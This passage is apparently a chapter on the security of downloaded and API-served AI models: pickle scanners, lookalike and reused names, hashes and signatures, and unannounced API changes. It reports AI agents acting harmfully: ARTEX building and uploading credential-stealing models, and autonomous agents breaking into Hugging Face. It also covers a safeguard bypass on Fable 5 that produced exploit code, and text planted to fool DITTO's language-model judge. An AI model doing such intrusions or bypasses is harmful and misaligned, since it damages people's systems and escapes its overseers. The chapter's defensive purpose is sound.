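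Version pinning was the most common safeguard in the projects that Gao and colleagues studied, but here it can prolong the risk, because a project that pinned its version of diffusers before May keeps the flaw until somebody upgrades. Pinning the model helps more. A developer who requests one exact revision of a repository should get the same configuration both times, which closes the timing gap, and will not receive any changes the publisher later makes to the template.

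### Malicious models from an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, two days before malspark's scan, the security company JFrog reported a campaign that used all three routes. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. A new account published what appeared to be a version of Meta's Llama model. Its configuration pointed to Python files that stole credentials, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was designed to break out of the template language. The Python files would start stealing credentials before the library read any weights.

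JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent that plans and carries out attacks on computer systems, had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent exposed the evidence by mistake when, fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the machine that had made it and published that machine's secrets, including an API key, a database password and the agent's task list. JFrog has not identified the person who directed the agent.

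About five hours later the same account published a second model under another name. It contained only code and no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Most were tests or were meant to store stolen data. The storage repositories were empty, so JFrog knows of no victim.

Standard protections would have stopped parts of this attack. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the two pickle files, and transformers renders templates in a sandbox that blocks the escape. Neither protection helps a developer who has switched on trust_remote_code. The case suggests that AI agents will make it easier to produce many malware variants under new names, which matters for a hub that removes malicious accounts one at a time. It does not show that an AI agent can write malware that people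 could not, since the methods were all known.

### What file scanners look for and how often they err

Most pickle scanners read a file's instructions without running them and check the names of the functions it imports. ModelScan mainly uses a list of forbidden functions and Fickling a list of permitted ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two.

Function names alone can't reliably distinguish safe models from attacks, because both can use the same functions. Many YOLO models, for example, make harmless use of a standard Python function that looks up part of an object by name, but an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous. DITTO therefore tracks what the file does with each function. It simulates the loading process, records the risky steps instead of executing them, and discards routine ones. A language model then judges whether the remaining steps look like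 the ordinary rebuilding of a model.

Qin and colleagues tested all four scanners on 959 harmless model files and 92 malicious ones.

| Scanner | Files it could scan (%) | Harmless files flagged (%) | Malicious files missed (%) | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3 | 28.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9 | 99.5 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100 | 0.7 | 0 | 4.2 |

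The two error rates cover only the files that each scanner could read. This makes the older scanners look better than they are, because seven of the malicious files came in packaging that none of the three could open, although the AI libraries would have loaded them. PickleScan's miss rate of zero means that it caught every malicious file it could read. A developer should therefore treat "could not scan" as a failed test. Fickling missed few malicious files, but it also flagged nearly every harmless one, so its warnings are not a reason to reject any particular file.

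DITTO's result is much better, but its developers assembled the test set, and many of the malicious files in it are demonstrations from earlier research. The result also depends on the language model DITTO uses to judge files. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly obvious demonstrations that do little damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no errors. An attacker could also add text to the file to make the language model classify the code as harmless. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that is weak evidence that it would resist attackers who can keep trying.

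Attackers have got past the scanners on Hugging Face. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models there that had apparently gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). The files were deliberately broken partway through, and the dangerous functions came before the break, so Python would run them before it hit the error. The scanner, PickleScan, reported the error but did not flag the functions. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner. An unconfirmed account, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), describes another file with a hidden program that stayed up for three days in March 2026 and was downloaded 108 times, without any scanner on the site flagging it.

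Pickle scanners and antivirus programs raised no alert on the GGUF trojan's live files. KIberblick points out that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. A language model with nine billion weights takes about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. Malspark has published a free scanner, gguf-radar, that looks for hidden bytes and suspicious templates. KIberblick had not tested it and advised developers to read its code before running it, and to run it in isolation.

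### Unsafe formats and malicious files

A pickle file is unsafe because it could run an attacker's code, but statistics can mislead if they don't separate the files that could do this from the files that do. Of the pickle files in the survey by Qin and colleagues, 8,859 had a valid scan result on Hugging Face. The site labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found no malicious behaviour, and most of the files were ordinary YOLO models.

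The researchers also inspected 685 pickle files without a valid scan result and found nothing malicious. The survey could therefore be reported as finding 9,544 files in an unsafe format, 21 files labelled "unsafe", or no confirmed malicious files among the 706 inspected. The last figure does not show that the hub is free of malicious files, because the researchers did not inspect the thousands of files marked "safe" or "caution". Surveys that count software products containing flagged models need to be interpreted with the same care.

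The five repositories in malspark's report used a format that the DITTO paper classes among the safer ones, so a firm that only bans pickle would have let them in. It would also have rejected models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM that nobody has shown to be harmful. Banning pickle is still sensible for a firm that can get the same weights as safetensors, because it completely removes one route of attack with little effort. The firm still has to check the template and any repository code separately.

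### Loading a model in isolation

A developer who is unsure about a model can load it in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine created for the test. Any code in the file that runs will then run on a machine that holds no passwords, source code or customer data, and the developer deletes the machine afterwards. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in Communications of the ACM, recommends isolation for this reason, along with safe formats.

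How much isolation helps depends on what else is in the isolated environment. ARTEX, the agent behind the JFrog case, ran in a container. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* reports that the security company NebuSec set up decoy systems with booby-trapped files for ARTEX to find. In 33 of 36 trials, NebuSec's code ran inside the container with full administrator rights. Some of the traps were pickle files that ran code when the agent opened them. The container held API keys and database passwords and had unrestricted internet access, so confining the code to it protected very little. NebuSec recommends a disposable sandbox for each task, without secrets or administrator rights and with limited outbound connections.

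A firewall that allows all traffic to Hugging Face would not have stopped the data theft in the JFrog case, because the stolen data went to a repository there. ThreatRoundup suggests allowing downloads from the hub but blocking uploads. It is simpler still to download the files first and then load them with no network connection. For a model from an unknown source, a virtual machine is also safer than a container, given that Wiz broke out of the isolation on several AI platforms.

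A file that does nothing suspicious in a test may still be malicious. The trojan in the Mir2k files checks for virtual machines and analysis tools before it continues, and other malicious code could use similar checks to stay inactive until it runs on a real machine. Instead of relying on a test, the developer can load a pickle file once in isolation, save the weights as safetensors, and use only the new file in the product. The new file contains none of the original's code, whether or not that code ran during loading. For GGUF files, gguf-radar can write a new copy with the same weights and without the hidden bytes, and some runtimes let the developer replace the file's template with one they have reviewed.

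Isolation does not stop attacks that work through the model's output. The Mir2k model can still print its command in a sealed environment, and if a user runs that command on a Windows machine that has the model file, the attack takes place outside the isolated environment. An agent with permission to run commands on other systems can damage those systems wherever the model runs. Loading a model in isolation also leaves any backdoor in its weights intact.

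Isolation protects less once the model is in use, because the server that runs it has to receive users' messages. If the developer keeps the publisher's code in the product, that code can read every message the model reads. Network restrictions can limit where the code sends those messages, but it can still alter the answers users get.

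## Models published under a trusted name

File scans and isolated tests don't show who made a model, and most developers go by its name. They look for a publisher they trust, or write a model's name into their code and let a library fetch whatever the hub holds under that name. Attackers can exploit this habit by imitating a trusted name, registering a name that its owner has given up, or breaking into the hub.

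### The fake Privacy Filter

According to The Hacker News (2026), in April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in text. On 7 May, HiddenLayer identified malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The attacker had used OpenAI's model name under a different account, Open-OSS, which is the part before the slash.

The attacker had also copied OpenAI's model description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. The one real difference was that the instructions told users to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that steals saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

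Before Hugging Face disabled it, the repository topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and digits, and 153 of an adjective, a noun and digits. Only 10 fitted neither pattern, which is good evidence that most of the likes came from automated accounts.

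The evidence about the downloads is weaker, because HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown for them. Still, 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is almost four a second, which is hard to believe for a specialised tool from an unfamiliar account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeats HiddenLayer's figures, so it is not independent confirmation. The number of victims is unknown, because a download did no harm unless somebody ran the script on a Windows machine.

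Popularity is often the only thing a developer knows about an unfamiliar publisher, and this attacker probably faked it in less than a day. Fake popularity can also attract genuine users by moving a repository up the trending list. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same script. Another account had uploaded them on 24 April under names based on well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Some of the suspected fake accounts also followed that account, so one set of fake accounts can promote many repositories. A developer who wanted OpenAI's model would have been safer following the link to the hub from OpenAI's website.

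### A misspelt name and an abandoned one

In 2023, the French start-up Mithril Security showed that a false name can help spread a subtly altered model. For its PoisonGPT demonstration, it edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The model otherwise behaved normally, and its accuracy on one standard benchmark changed by only about 0.1 percentage points. Mithril uploaded it under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

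File scanners could not detect the false fact because it was in the model's weights. But the attack depended on somebody misreading or mistyping the name, and Mithril did it only as a demonstration.

Developers can also get the wrong model without making any mistake. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) investigated this in *Model Namespace Reuse* for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can then register its name. The new owner can upload a different model under the old model's name, and any program that loads the model by name alone will get the new one.

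If the owner deletes the account, programs that fetch its models stop working, so their developers may notice. Developers get no such warning if the owner first transfers the models to another account, for instance after one company buys another, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. If the owner later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes precedence over the redirect.

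Saraf and Balassiano found models from deleted accounts in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model with code that connected back to their own servers. When they deployed the models through the catalogues, the code ran on both services. It gave them access to a container with limited reach on Vertex AI, and to an environment on Azure from which an attacker could start to explore the customer's cloud account. Google marks such models with a green tick to show that it has verified they can run on Vertex AI, but a customer could easily mistake the tick for a check on who made them.

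The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that refer to models whose account names anyone could register. They give no exact number and report no case of a real attacker registering one. After they told Google about the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners have disappeared, and it now blocks their deployment. In September 2025, Unit 42 still considered the risk unresolved for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

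### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

A correct name does not protect developers if an intruder can change the files on the hub. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) has acknowledged that its models were responsible, including a research prototype that it never intended to release. Developers who use the hub mainly needed to know whether the intruder had altered any public models.

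Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are apps that the site hosts). The company also says it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The statement about models is weaker because it depends on how thoroughly the company could look for tampering, and the disclosure does not explain how it checked them. Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

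The company published more findings on 27 July. According to Elastic, a search and security company, the findings were that the customer content the agents accessed consisted of solutions to challenges in five datasets, and that there was still no evidence of tampering with other models on the hub. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents had obtained write permissions, but Hugging Face found that no unauthorised change had shipped through its software supply chain.

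As far as anyone knows, the intrusion altered no public model. But this finding comes from Hugging Face's investigation of its own systems, which outsiders cannot repeat. A developer who had recorded a model's hash before July could check that one model independently.

### Fixing the version and comparing hashes

The simplest remedy is to request one exact version of a model. Every saved version in a Hugging Face repository has its own identifier. The library fetches the newest version by default, but a developer's code can include an identifier to request a specific one. Git, the version-control system behind the hub, computes the identifier from the files and their history, so an attacker who takes over an abandoned name cannot attach the old identifier to different files. If the requested version is missing, the library reports an error instead of loading the attacker's model.

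Fixing the version does not help a developer who chose the wrong repository. A developer who fixed the version of Open-OSS/privacy-filter would have kept downloading the same malware. Fixing the version also relies on the hub to return the right files for the identifier, which an intruder at the hub might prevent. For sensitive products, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning a model, then copying it to storage the firm controls. They also advise firms to search their code for model names, including in comments and default settings, where people tend to overlook them.

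A cryptographic hash lets the developer check the files themselves. It is a function H that turns a file of any size into a short string, usually of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that gives it too. The developer gets the expected value h from a trusted source, downloads the file m, computes H(m), and loads the file only if

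H(m) = h

For a model made up of many files, the developer needs a manifest, which is a list of all the files with their hashes.

The check is only as reliable as the source of h. If h is on the same web page as the file, anyone who can replace the file can probably replace h too. The publisher of the fake Privacy Filter could have posted a correct hash of its malware. A hash the developer recorded at the first download will reveal later changes, but not whether the first copy was genuine.

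Many systems that run models skip this check. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) studied KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers. In the usual set-up, KServe downloads the model again whenever it starts another copy of the service, without checking whether the model has changed. If somebody changes the stored model between two downloads, customers of the same product may get answers from different models. Kubernetes can check an ordinary program's signature before starting it, but KServe downloads the model only after that check.

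Checking a model's hash adds little delay if the hash is computed during the download. In Kliukovkin's tests, this added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, whereas computing the hash in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 per cent. Kliukovkin has proposed building hash and signature checks into KServe's download step, but in July 2026 the KServe community was still reviewing the proposal.

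### What a valid signature proves

A publisher's signature gives the developer a trustworthy source for the hashes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for such signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The publisher uses a secret key to sign a manifest, which lists the hashes of the model's files. The developer verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. An attacker can replace the files and write a new manifest, but cannot sign it as the publisher without the secret key.

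The user also has to know whose signature to expect. With Sigstore, one of the signing systems that OMS supports, the publisher signs under an identity such as an email address, and a login provider confirms that identity. In the example from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user gives the checking program the model, the signature, the expected identity and the name of the login provider.

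IBM signs its Granite language models this way and tells users to check that the signature comes from a particular IBM email address. If a firm downloads a Granite model and the check succeeds, it knows that somebody who controlled that IBM identity signed exactly these files, and that nobody has changed them since. This holds even if the files came from a breached hub or a stranger's USB stick.

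Suppose an attacker uploads an altered Granite model under a similar account name and signs it. This signature is also valid, but the attacker could not sign as IBM. The firm's check therefore rejects the model only if it requires IBM's identity rather than accepting any valid signature.

Even a genuine IBM signature would not prove that the model is safe. If poisoned web documents had entered Granite's training data, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, IBM could sign the model without knowing about the backdoor. An attacker who had broken into IBM's training systems could also plant a backdoor before IBM signed the model. Google (2025), which helped develop the signing software, gives its assurance only on the condition that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. HiddenLayer, another of the developers, gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates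 carried malware under a valid signature. A signature also does not show that the publisher trained the model as it claims. Showing that would take the proofs or hardware records that the customers described by Goldwasser and colleagues would need.

| Remedy | Lookalike account | Abandoned name with a new owner | Intruder replaces files on the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | No help | The download fails instead of fetching the new model | Helps only if the hub still returns the right files |
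| Hash recorded from an earlier genuine copy | Exposes an altered copy, if the developer has such a hash | Exposes the change | Exposes the change |
| Signature from the expected publisher | Exposes the fake | Exposes the change | Exposes the change, unless the intruder can also sign as the publisher |

### Compressed copies of signed models

People who run language models on their own machines often use quantised versions instead of the files the original publisher signed. These versions store each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. They are usually made by a third party, and as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the original signature does not cover them. The third party can sign its own version, but a dishonest one can just as easily sign a version with a backdoor.

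Users could check for such tampering if somebody repeated the conversion from the original weights and compared the resulting file with the published one. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found that none of the 198 with suitable files had a complete record of what was needed to repeat the conversion. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data (statistics that guide the compression) could at least in principle be obtained, but no publisher had fully recorded the software environment.

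The environment matters because one compiler may round after a multiplication and again after the addition that follows, while another rounds only once, at the end. This small difference can change which values the conversion program stores, so a mismatch between two conversions of the same model does not prove tampering.

The result of 0 out of 198 makes the problem look worse than it is, because the GGUF format has no field for the environment and no file could have passed that part of the test. Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. On a common type of processor, they reproduced seven exactly, after finding the right compiler setting and copying the publisher's choice of precision for each part of the model. Publishers could make most such conversions checkable by recording a few more details.

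After a decade of work, more than 96 per cent of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when somebody rebuilds them. For a model, though, an exact match would prove only that nobody tampered with it during conversion.

### How widely publishers sign models in 2026

One large publisher signs its models routinely, but signing is mostly experimental elsewhere. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM still calls its signing feature experimental. OpenSSF names Google's Kaggle as another hub with OpenSSF Model Signing, but calls its work there a prototype. Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Technology previews* lists a tool that checks a model's signature before running the model, but the company does not yet recommend the tool for production use.

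On Hugging Face, publishers can sign the changes they make to a repository. But *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the site did not show users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own report of which signatures were valid. If that is still the case, these signatures offer little protection against an intruder who controls the site.

The share of published models that are signed is unknown, and it would not show how many users check the signatures. Kliukovkin says that publishers do sign models, but found that verification at download "remains manual". Users therefore probably ignore many signatures.

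A firm can review a model once, sign the reviewed copy with its own key, and set its servers to refuse anything else, all without waiting for publishers. This blocks later changes by a new account owner, an intruder at the hub or an employee who lacks the key, but it does not protect against a backdoor that the review missed.

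## When an API provider changes or withdraws a model

A firm that calls a model through an API has no file to sign or compare with a known hash. The provider can change the model between requests or stop offering it, even when the firm buys access directly from the company that made it.

### What can change behind the same name

A developer's program sends each request to a web address and names the model it wants. Where a downloaded model computes y = f(x, w), an API returns something closer to

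y = g(f(s + x, w))

where s is a set of hidden instructions that the provider may put in front of the customer's input, and g stands for filters that can block or replace an answer. The provider can change s, w and g while the address and the model's name stay the same. A stricter filter, for example, can turn a useful answer into a refusal without anybody retraining the model.

The calculation of f can change too. A provider can run the same weights at lower numerical precision to save money, or move them to a different kind of chip that rounds differently. The rounding errors are tiny, but if two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, an error can decide between them. Because a language model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, the rest of the answer may then be quite different.

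Many providers offer a model under both a general name, which they can point at a newer version at any time, and a dated name, which refers to one saved version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test that Kirgis and colleagues ran twice, two months apart, on ChatGPT-5 under a general name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. To avoid such changes, developers should request a dated version. If the provider keeps its word, this fixes the weights until that version is retired, but usually not the filters, numerical precision or hardware.

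### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was the first well-known measurement of such changes. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. *ChatLog* (2023) had already begun recording ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, but according to Chen and colleagues it found mostly small shifts, below 5 per cent.

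In their best-known test, Chen and colleagues gave the models 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime, once directly and once with an instruction to reason step by step.

| Correct answers (%) | March, direct | March, step by step | June, direct | June, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.6 | 84.0 | 51.0 | 51.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5 | 49.6 | 60.4 | 76.2 |

With the instruction, GPT-4 lost 32.9 points between March and June. Without it, GPT-4 lost only 8.6 points, so most of the drop came from GPT-4 no longer following the instruction. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it called nearly every number composite, which is correct for half the numbers in this set. GPT-3.5 improved over the same months. In March it tended to answer "No" before reasoning, and in June it reasoned first.

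In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the study confused what a model can do with what it does in response to a particular prompt. The study's first version had tested only primes. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), the two found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", and that the decline disappeared on 500 composite numbers. The revised study, which is the source of the table, tested both kinds of number and still found a large drop. In the revised tests, the March version got most numbers of both kinds right when it reasoned step by step, so it was doing more than guessing "prime".

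The criticism is stronger for the programming test. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 per cent on 50 easy problems, but Chen and colleagues also report more formatting mistakes in June. A correct program won't run if the model surrounds it with the marks that a chat window uses to display code, so at least part of the fall reflects formatting, not a loss of programming ability. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no evidence of lost ability, only that some prompts now needed slightly different wording. Zou himself told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it is very difficult to say whether the models are getting better or worse in general.

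This distinction matters less to developers, because their product keeps sending the old prompts. A product that runs the model's code automatically will stop working whether the code is wrong or only badly formatted. The study is good evidence that a new version can break a product, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable. OpenAI was offering both versions when the researchers ran their tests, so a customer who had requested the March version by its date could have stayed on it for the time being.

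### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and September 2025, overlapping faults in the servers that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse, although the company had not released new weights. Requesting a model by its dated name would not have protected customers from these faults, which Anthropic describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Corrupted output | Probable tokens lost |
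|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 26 August |
| Main repair | 4 September | 2 September | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | No figure | No figure |
| What customers saw | Worse answers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Worse answers, on some attempts and not others |

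The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4, which could read up to a million tokens at once. A routine load-balancing change made this much more common from 29 August. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some customers got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The fault was much less common on Amazon's cloud, where it affected 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak.

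In the third fault, a mismatch in numerical precision on Google's TPU chips could change Claude's answers. To write each token, Claude calculates the probability of every candidate token, discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. On TPUs, it calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates programs for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. The most probable token could then differ between steps, and it sometimes dropped out altogether.

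Anthropic had worked around a form of this problem in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. This bug, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens, sometimes produced completely wrong results. It depended on details such as how many requests the chip was handling together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

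Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month, and it fixed the first fault 30 days after the fault began. The early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and the company's privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where the faults occurred.

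Customers had even less information. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted the notices on Anthropic's status page on 9 September. Anthropic gave dates for each model but said only that the main fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may be fair for the whole month, but a developer whose product was busiest in the worst hour on 31 August could have had bad answers to about one request in six. Anthropic published the detailed figures on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began, when its *Model output quality* (2025) marked the incident as resolved.

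All these numbers come from Anthropic, and customers cannot check them or the company's statement that it never lowers quality to cope with heavy demand. The company admits enough mistakes to make the account believable, but one provider's report is little evidence of how common such faults are elsewhere.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Customers notice a withdrawn model immediately, but may have no time to replace it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only selected partners could use. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the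 order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Willison (2026) recorded the cutoff with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The API still worked shortly before 9.58 pm and returned an error at 9.59 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. Willison had read the public statement by 9.01 pm, so customers following the news had about an hour's warning or slightly more. The error message directed customers to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, but the API did not switch them to it automatically.

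Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it found that less capable models could do the same. This is mainly Anthropic's account, because the company says the government's letter gave no specific reasons. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after being unavailable for about 18 days. That outage alone would have put any product that depended entirely on Fable 5 out of service for 5 per cent of the year.

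After the suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers need to consider whether they should have controls for establishing users' nationality. A small firm with customers abroad would find it hard to obey an order that applied only to foreigners if it had nothing but its users' email addresses.

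### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor, a popular code editor that offers models from several companies, got much longer notice. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying models to the editor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

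The 76 days from the announcement to the proposed cut-off were the longest notice the contract provided for. OpenAI also said it would give Cursor none of its future models, so Cursor could have started to fall behind its competitors before it lost access. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), Cursor's users could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor with their own API keys, at standard prices.

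In the end, OpenAI never cut off access. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended the arrangement on 12 November with no new end date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the agreement includes stronger protections for how the models and their outputs can be used, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. The editor's makers and users had by then spent 96 days planning for the loss of access.

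Cursor lost its secure supply because its owner changed, and Fable 5's customers lost theirs because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government. Neither withdrawal resulted from a fault in the downstream developers' products. A developer who checks only a model's accuracy and safety will miss both kinds of risk.

### Why providers change models without asking

A provider that can change a model at any time can also fix it for every customer at once. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, and customers didn't have to install anything. By contrast, projects that had pinned an old version of the diffusers library stayed exposed until someone upgraded it.

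Asking customers first would leave a known weakness open while they decided, and explaining a security change in advance could help attackers find the weakness. But quick changes can also disrupt customers' products. Anthropic says the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, and the user gets a notice. A coding product that worked well on Fable 5 in June could therefore give different answers in July, even though neither its code nor the model name had changed.

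Anthropic at least announced this change. Willison (2023) was sceptical that GPT-4 was getting worse, but complained about the lack of release notes and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changes in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways". Providers could address most of this complaint without delaying security fixes, by making the change first and describing it within a day or two. A short notice that a filter has become stricter would save developers from searching their own code for the fault.

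### Data held by the provider and its contractors

A provider may keep copies of the requests it answers, and its retention terms can differ between models, so developers should check the terms again whenever they switch. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get past the safeguards, and it acknowledged that this policy change had real downsides with customers. Developers who had promised to delete their own customers' data immediately could not have used Fable 5 without breaking that promise.

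The longer a provider keeps data, the more an intruder can steal, but limiting staff access to the data can make faults harder to find, as Anthropic discovered in 2025. Besides the retention period, a developer should find out who at the provider can read the data, whether the provider trains models on it, and which contractors receive any of it.

A breach at an API provider's contractor can expose data about the provider's customers. In November 2025, an attacker broke into the systems of Mixpanel, an analytics company that measured how developers used OpenAI's API website, and exported data about OpenAI's customers. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that the attacker got in through a phishing text message and that Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 8 November. OpenAI gives the date as 9 November. OpenAI disclosed the breach to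 the public on 26 November.

The data could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Data breach at OpenAI through analytics provider Mixpanel platform* (2025). OpenAI says no chats, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details leaked. The direct harm was therefore small, but a criminal could learn from the data who holds OpenAI accounts and how to reach them. A convincing fake message from OpenAI could then trick a developer into giving away an API key. SecurityBrief Asia reports that OpenAI warned customers about such messages, reminded them that it never asks for API keys by email, and began wider security audits of its contractors.

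Downstream developers could not have prevented this, since few customers know which analytics company their supplier uses. But developers can reduce the damage by using a separate email address for the account, setting a spending limit on each API key, and replacing keys regularly.

### Regression tests

A regression test reruns a fixed set of inputs and compares the new answers with earlier ones. For a product built on an API, the inputs should come from tasks the product handles and use its real prompts. The developer runs the test before launch, then every day and whenever the provider announces a change.

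Language models often give different answers to the same question, so some answers will change even if the model hasn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that in work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, the same version disagreed with itself on 2.8 per cent of repeated questions in one case and 7.0 per cent in another. If a share p of answers changes by chance and the test has n independent questions, the expected number of changes is np, with a standard deviation of

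√(np(1 − p))

With 200 questions and p = 0.07, the developer should expect about 14 changed answers, give or take 4. More than about 21 would be worth investigating.

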